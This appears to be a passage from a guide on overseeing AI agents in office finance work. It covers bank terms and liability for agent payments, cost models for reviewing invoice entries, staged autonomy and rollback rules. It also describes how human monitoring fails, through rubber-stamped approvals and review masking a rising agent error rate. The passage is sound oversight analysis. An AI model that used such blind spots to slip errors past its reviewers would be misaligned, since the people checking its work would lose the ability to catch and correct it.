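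Banks have recently made this position more explicit. Wells Fargo's new terms, effective from 24 November 2026, allow the bank to treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*). According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), customers must also keep evidence that they have withdrawn an agent's access, and they remain responsible for its actions until they notify the bank. The terms are subject to applicable law, so they can't remove a consumer's protection under Regulation E.

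Other banks restrict such agents from the start. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. Bank of America is limiting their access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. These restrictions apply to agents that operate the bank's own website or app. They wouldn't stop an agent from entering a wrong amount in the ledger that an employee later uses to make the payment file.

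The sums can be far larger than £600. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and that users are responsible for such mistakes. In Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026), researchers argue that nobody currently has to repay a customer whose agent misreads an instruction and loses the money. Two companies can change that by contract. An office could ask the agent's vendor to accept liability for wrong payments, but it would have to do so before the first one, and it would need the source document and the agent's log to prove a claim.

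## Which controls suit which office tasks, and what do they cost?

If neither the bank nor the vendor will repay a mistaken payment, the office bears the loss. But checking everything an agent does might cost more than the agent saves. The right amount of checking depends on how much harm an unnoticed error could do, how much of that harm the office could undo, and how easily someone could compare the result with independent evidence.

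| Task | Harm from a silent error | Reversibility | Ease of checking | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summary | Usually low | High until somebody acts on it | Stated facts are easy to check, omissions hard | Log check that the agent opened the source; links to the source; occasional sampling |
| Customer record update | Low for a phone number, high for bank details | High if the old value survives | Easy with the customer's request open | Before-and-after comparison; sampling; a second person for bank details |
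| Invoice entry | Moderate | High until the payment leaves | Easy with the PDF open | Drafts; fixed rules; review of riskier invoices before payment; monthly comparison with supplier statements |
| Board forecast | High | The file is easy to restore, a decision is not | Hard | Inspection of the main formulas; a small example worked by hand; comparison with last year's actual figures |
| Outgoing payment | High | Low once the bank has paid | Easy with the source document open | Approval by a person who has the source open; delayed release; daily bank reconciliation |

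These assignments are a judgement based on the evidence about reviewers, rules and rollback, not the result of a trial.

The forecast and the payment could both do serious harm, but they need different checks. Someone can confirm the payment amount against the invoice in a minute or two. There is no document to check the forecast against, so a director who glances at the total and approves it has checked very little. The office would do better to pay someone to spend an afternoon checking the formulas.

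A task can also move to a different row when people use its result in a new way. If a manager pastes an internal summary into a board paper, the summary needs a proper check at that point, because nobody has checked it with a board decision in mind.

### Checking 10,000 invoices a month

Suppose an agent enters 10,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong. The figures in this example are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, and an office should substitute its own.

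| Assumption | Value | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 1% of 10,000 | 100 errors |
| Clerk's time, including overheads | £24 an hour, or 40p a minute | |
| Typing an invoice by hand | 3 minutes | £12,000 |
| The agent and its software | 25p an invoice | £2,500 |
| Invoices that fixed rules flag | 60 wrong and 140 correct | 200 flags |
| Dealing with a flag | 10 minutes | £800 |
| Comparing an invoice with its PDF | 2 minutes | £8,000 for all 10,000 |

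Before any further review, the agent saves £12,000 − £2,500 − £800 = £8,700 a month, and 40 errors get past the rules.

If reviewers look at every invoice and independently catch 60% of the remaining errors, they find 24 and leave 16. If they miss the same errors as the rules, all 40 remain despite the £8,000 spent on review. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of misses, 28 remain. The number left depends largely on whether the reviewers read the PDFs or only the rules' output.

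The office could also review only the 1,500 riskiest invoices, such as poor scans, bills without a purchase order and the first bill from a new supplier. Suppose these contain 25 of the 40 remaining errors, and reviewers again catch 60%.

| Policy | Cost of further review | Errors remaining | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | £0 | 40 | £8,700 |
| Rules and full review, independent misses | £8,000 | 16 | £700 |
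| Rules and full review, identical misses | £8,000 | 40 | £700 |
| Rules and review of the riskiest 1,500 | £1,200 | 25 | £7,500 |

Full review costs more than the agent saves when

*N* × *t* × *w* > *S*

where *N* is the number of invoices, *t* the minutes per check, *w* the cost of a minute and *S* the saving before review. Here the limit is about 2 minutes 10 seconds per invoice. At three minutes, full review costs £12,000, and the office would save £3,300 a month by going back to typing. Doubling the wage raises the limit only to about two and a half minutes, because typing becomes more expensive too. The comparison leaves out the clerks' own typing errors, as well as the cost of the errors that remain under each policy.

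The choice between full and selective review can depend on that last cost. Selective review finds 15 errors for £1,200, or £80 each. Reviewing the other 8,500 invoices costs a further £6,800 and finds nine more errors, at about £756 each. Full review is therefore worth the extra money only if the average error in that group would cost the office more than £756. The £600 overpayment to the electricity company would cost less than that, and a regular supplier would probably refund it. An error on a £50,000 invoice could easily cost more, which is a reason to include every large invoice in selective review.

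Selective review works only if the office can predict where the errors are. A random sample of 1,500 invoices would contain about six errors, and finding one would cost £333 on average, the same as with full review. The office should therefore also check a random sample of the invoices it considers safe. Checking 300 a month would cost £240 and could show that errors had shifted into that group.

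Some targets are out of reach however much people review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest share of an agent's work that people have to check. If *s* is the share of work that is right before review, *q* the share that must be right afterwards, and *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, they must check at least

(*q* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) × *c*)

After the rules have run, 99.6% of the invoices are right. If reviewers pick invoices at random and catch 60% of the errors in those they check, they would have to check 83% of the invoices to leave no more than 20 errors. For a target of 15 errors, the formula gives 104%, so even checking every invoice would not be enough. To meet that target, the office would need better rules, better reviewers or a better agent.

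### How long checking takes

The result depends heavily on the two-minute assumption. The 12 participants in the study of the redesigned trace display took roughly four minutes on average to reject a wrong answer with either display. At four minutes an invoice, full review would cost £16,000 a month. However, matching one amount to one PDF should be quicker than the web tasks in that study. The averages also leave out the wrong answers that people accepted.

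The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders and interviewed 20 people. It found that leaders have to review more AI-generated work while keeping up quality and developing their staff, according to *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026). This suggests that the burden of checking is growing, but doesn't show how many hours it takes.

People outside the team that uses the agent can also lose time. In a survey reported in the Guardian's *AI tools churn out 'workslop' for many US employees* (2025), over 40% of full-time US employees had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work passed on by colleagues. Walther (2026), in *AI Workslop*, describes this as productivity becoming "someone else's problem". If the accounts team's agent saves three minutes on an invoice and a project manager later spends an hour tracing a wrong charge, the accounts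 team's figures include only the saving. A count of recipients doesn't measure how much time they lost, so an office needs to measure this itself. It could record the time spent over a week on checks, false flags, corrections and questions from other departments.

The saving may also be smaller than it looks. A report by the consultancy Accenture and the Wharton School modelled a $60 billion company and estimated that agents would bring $1.7 billion a year in productivity gains. *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, by 2028, about a third of those gains were "capacity freed", hours that are worth something only if managers redirect them. In the invoice example, the agent frees 500 hours of typing. If the clerks have nothing else to do with that time, the office hasn't saved £12,000. Full review, which takes about 333 hours, then costs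 the office very little extra, and selective review loses much of its advantage.

### Who answers for an agent's error

Managers say it is unclear who should answer for AI failures as companies give the systems more autonomy, according to a Wharton study that found opinion split (Bramwell, 2026, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*). *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found that studies variously point to the chief technology officer, the vendor, the board or someone else. In a survey by the software company Asana, reported by Startups Magazine, workers divided the blame among several groups, with 20% naming the end user and 18% the IT team. In the Conference Board's survey, 37% of leaders said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear.

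This uncertainty may affect how carefully people check. In an experiment by Wiles and her team, 1,261 managers, directors and executives had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. SUCCESS reports that one group believed an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, another a human colleague called Alex, and a third an AI team member called Alex-3. Overall, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, according to MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. But among managers whose organisations already had "AI employees", those reviewing Alex-3's documents checked 16% less intensively than those reviewing the unnamed tool's. They also shifted responsibility from themselves towards the AI.

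PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* also reports that managers were 44% more likely to pass an AI employee's work on for another review, a figure that probably describes the same subgroup. Its subheading says managers catch fewer mistakes when AI has a job title, which is too broad because the result didn't hold across the whole sample. Organisations with AI employees may also differ from others in ways that affect checking. One manager's organisation had named its agent Kevin and then used that name when assigning blame. Even with weak evidence, an office loses nothing by calling its invoice agent "invoice agent" instead of giving it a human name.

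Kropp, who discussed the research with Fortune (2026), argued that AI can't be accountable because nobody can hire it, fire it or review its performance. A person does have to be responsible for the process, but naming someone isn't enough.

An owner needs time to check the work. Comparing all 10,000 invoices with their PDFs takes about 333 hours a month, or two full-time jobs. If the office names a bookkeeper as owner and sets aside five hours a week, the bookkeeper can check about 600 invoices a month, or 6%. Blaming the bookkeeper for an error in the other 94% won't help anyone catch the next one. An owner who can't check everything should at least be able to choose which invoices to check.

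The owner also needs the authority to stop the agent, hold a payment, get the source documents and refuse to let the agent take on more work. Spotting a misread bill does little good if only the IT department can hold the payment file. Accenture and Wharton recommend assigning decision rights before agents go live, which is much easier than settling them after something has gone wrong.

Senior staff don't necessarily check more carefully. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees. The difference doesn't show whose trust was justified, but it is a reason not to choose the owner by rank.

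Managers may also overestimate how well they have prepared that person. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) compares the views of leaders and employees, using a survey of 1,416 people at large US companies by Wharton and the research firm GBK Collective. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that 78% of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. It also reports that 58% of companies with a designated chief AI officer had strong returns, compared with 24% of those that had added the job to an existing executive's duties. Dedicated time may be part of the reason, although companies that already earn strong returns can more easily afford the post, and strong returns don't necessarily mean fewer errors.

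### Widening and narrowing autonomy

Many companies have not yet handed much over. In the Wharton and GBK survey, 67% reported using agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let them act autonomously. An office could move between these positions in stages. For an invoice agent, they might be:

1. The agent prepares drafts, and a clerk compares every draft with its PDF before posting it.
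2. The agent posts bills under £1,000 from familiar suppliers. The clerk checks all the others, plus a random sample of what the agent posted.
3. The office raises the limit or adds another type of invoice, one change at a time.

Payments still need a person's approval at every stage.

The decision to move on should depend on the agent's error rate before anyone corrects its work. In the invoice example, rules and independent reviewers together remove 84% of the errors. If the agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of correct invoices after review falls only from 99.84% to 99.68%. A manager who watches that figure might not notice the change, or might even conclude from it that the reviewers are unnecessary. Azevedo calls this effect masking. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets two thirds of its work right, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and 90% of the delivered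 work is correct. An office can avoid the problem by keeping the agent's original entries next to the corrected ones and checking a random sample of the originals.

The evidence also has to cover the kind of work the office wants to hand over. Suppose an agent has entered 3,000 domestic invoices and 12 foreign ones without an error. The domestic record is good evidence that its error rate on domestic invoices is below about 0.1%. The foreign record is much weaker evidence, because an agent that gets a fifth of foreign invoices wrong would still enter 12 in a row correctly about 7% of the time. Pooling the two records into 3,012 invoices without an error hides this difference.

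Azevedo's model shows how this works for any rare task. The agent's score on each kind of task settles at

(*ηs* + *δs*₀) / (*η* + *δ*)

where *s* is its true success rate, *s*₀ the office's starting assumption, *η* the rate at which new results arrive and *δ* the rate at which old ones lose relevance. With a true success rate of 80%, a starting assumption of 50% and *δ* = 2, a common task with *η* = 10 gets a score of 75%. A rare one with *η* = 1 gets only 60%, though the agent is equally good at both, because the office sees too few new results to move far from its starting assumption. This is a theory, which Azevedo tested mainly on simulated data, but it gives a sensible default for rare work: keep checking.

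An agent can also have a good record because it has only done easy work. If it passes every blurred scan to a clerk, its 3,000 correct entries don't show how it would handle one, which is a good reason to keep the referral rule. To learn about rare cases sooner, the office can run the agent on old ones with known answers. If the agent processed 59 foreign invoices from the archive without an error, that would be good evidence that its error rate on similar invoices is below 5%.

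The office should decide in advance which results will lead it to reduce the agent's autonomy again, because managers will be reluctant to give up the savings later. One possible rule is to return to the previous stage of autonomy if reviewers find four or more errors in a random sample of 300. If the true error rate is 0.5%, chance would trigger the rule about 7% of the time. If the rate has risen to 2%, the rule would trigger about 85% of the time, provided reviewers recognise every error.

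The office should respond to some events without waiting for a sample. A single payment to the wrong company should put that type of work back under full review until someone has found the cause. A change of model should also trigger full review, at least until a new sample has been checked. If reviewers begin to miss planted errors, the office needs to fix the review before it trusts any clean results.

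A written rule may also help the office to act at all after an incident. Nordqvist reports that in IBM's survey, only 40% of organisations whose boards or senior leaders had dealt with an AI incident in the past year changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Executives were describing their own companies, and some incidents may not have called for a new policy, but a good policy would already specify what happens after an incident.

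### Approve first or reverse quickly?

Supporters of strict prior approval can point out that reversal only helps once someone notices the error, and people tend to miss silent errors. A mistaken bank transfer may be unrecoverable by the monthly reconciliation. A wrong forecast can change a decision even if someone later restores the file. Approval also leaves a record of who accepted the action, which makes it harder to shift the blame to someone else.

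One argument against requiring approval for everything is that people may approve requests without checking them carefully. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, and only about one tester in seven refused a visibly dangerous command. If an office sends every phone number change to a manager, the manager may click through them quickly, and changes may also wait in a queue. With lighter checks, the manager could spend that time on a few important items. A finished record is also often easier to judge than a proposed action, and if the system stores the old phone number, correcting a mistake takes seconds.

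A rough calculation can help to decide between them. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error beforehand, and *L* the average extra cost of leaving it until later, including errors that nobody ever finds. A prior check that costs *k* is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*

With a 1% error rate and a 60% detection rate, an 80p check is worth making only if the average extra loss, *L*, exceeds £133. A wrong phone number will rarely cost that much. Suppose *L* is £10,000 for a payment to a new bank account. The check is then worth making even if only one such payment in 5,000 is wrong, because it saves an average of £1.20 (0.0002 × 0.6 × £10,000).

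The result of the calculation depends on the detection rate, *d*. If the person approving a payment doesn't look at the bill, *d* is close to zero for a misread amount, and the prompt wastes money however large the payment. Strict approval therefore makes sense for payments, disclosures and binding offers, provided that the approver has the source open and time to read it. Lighter checks are better for most internal records, but someone has to look at a sample while errors can still be reversed. No published trial seems to have tested both policies on the same office work, so an unsure office could try each on half its customer updates for a month and compare errors, hours and complaints.
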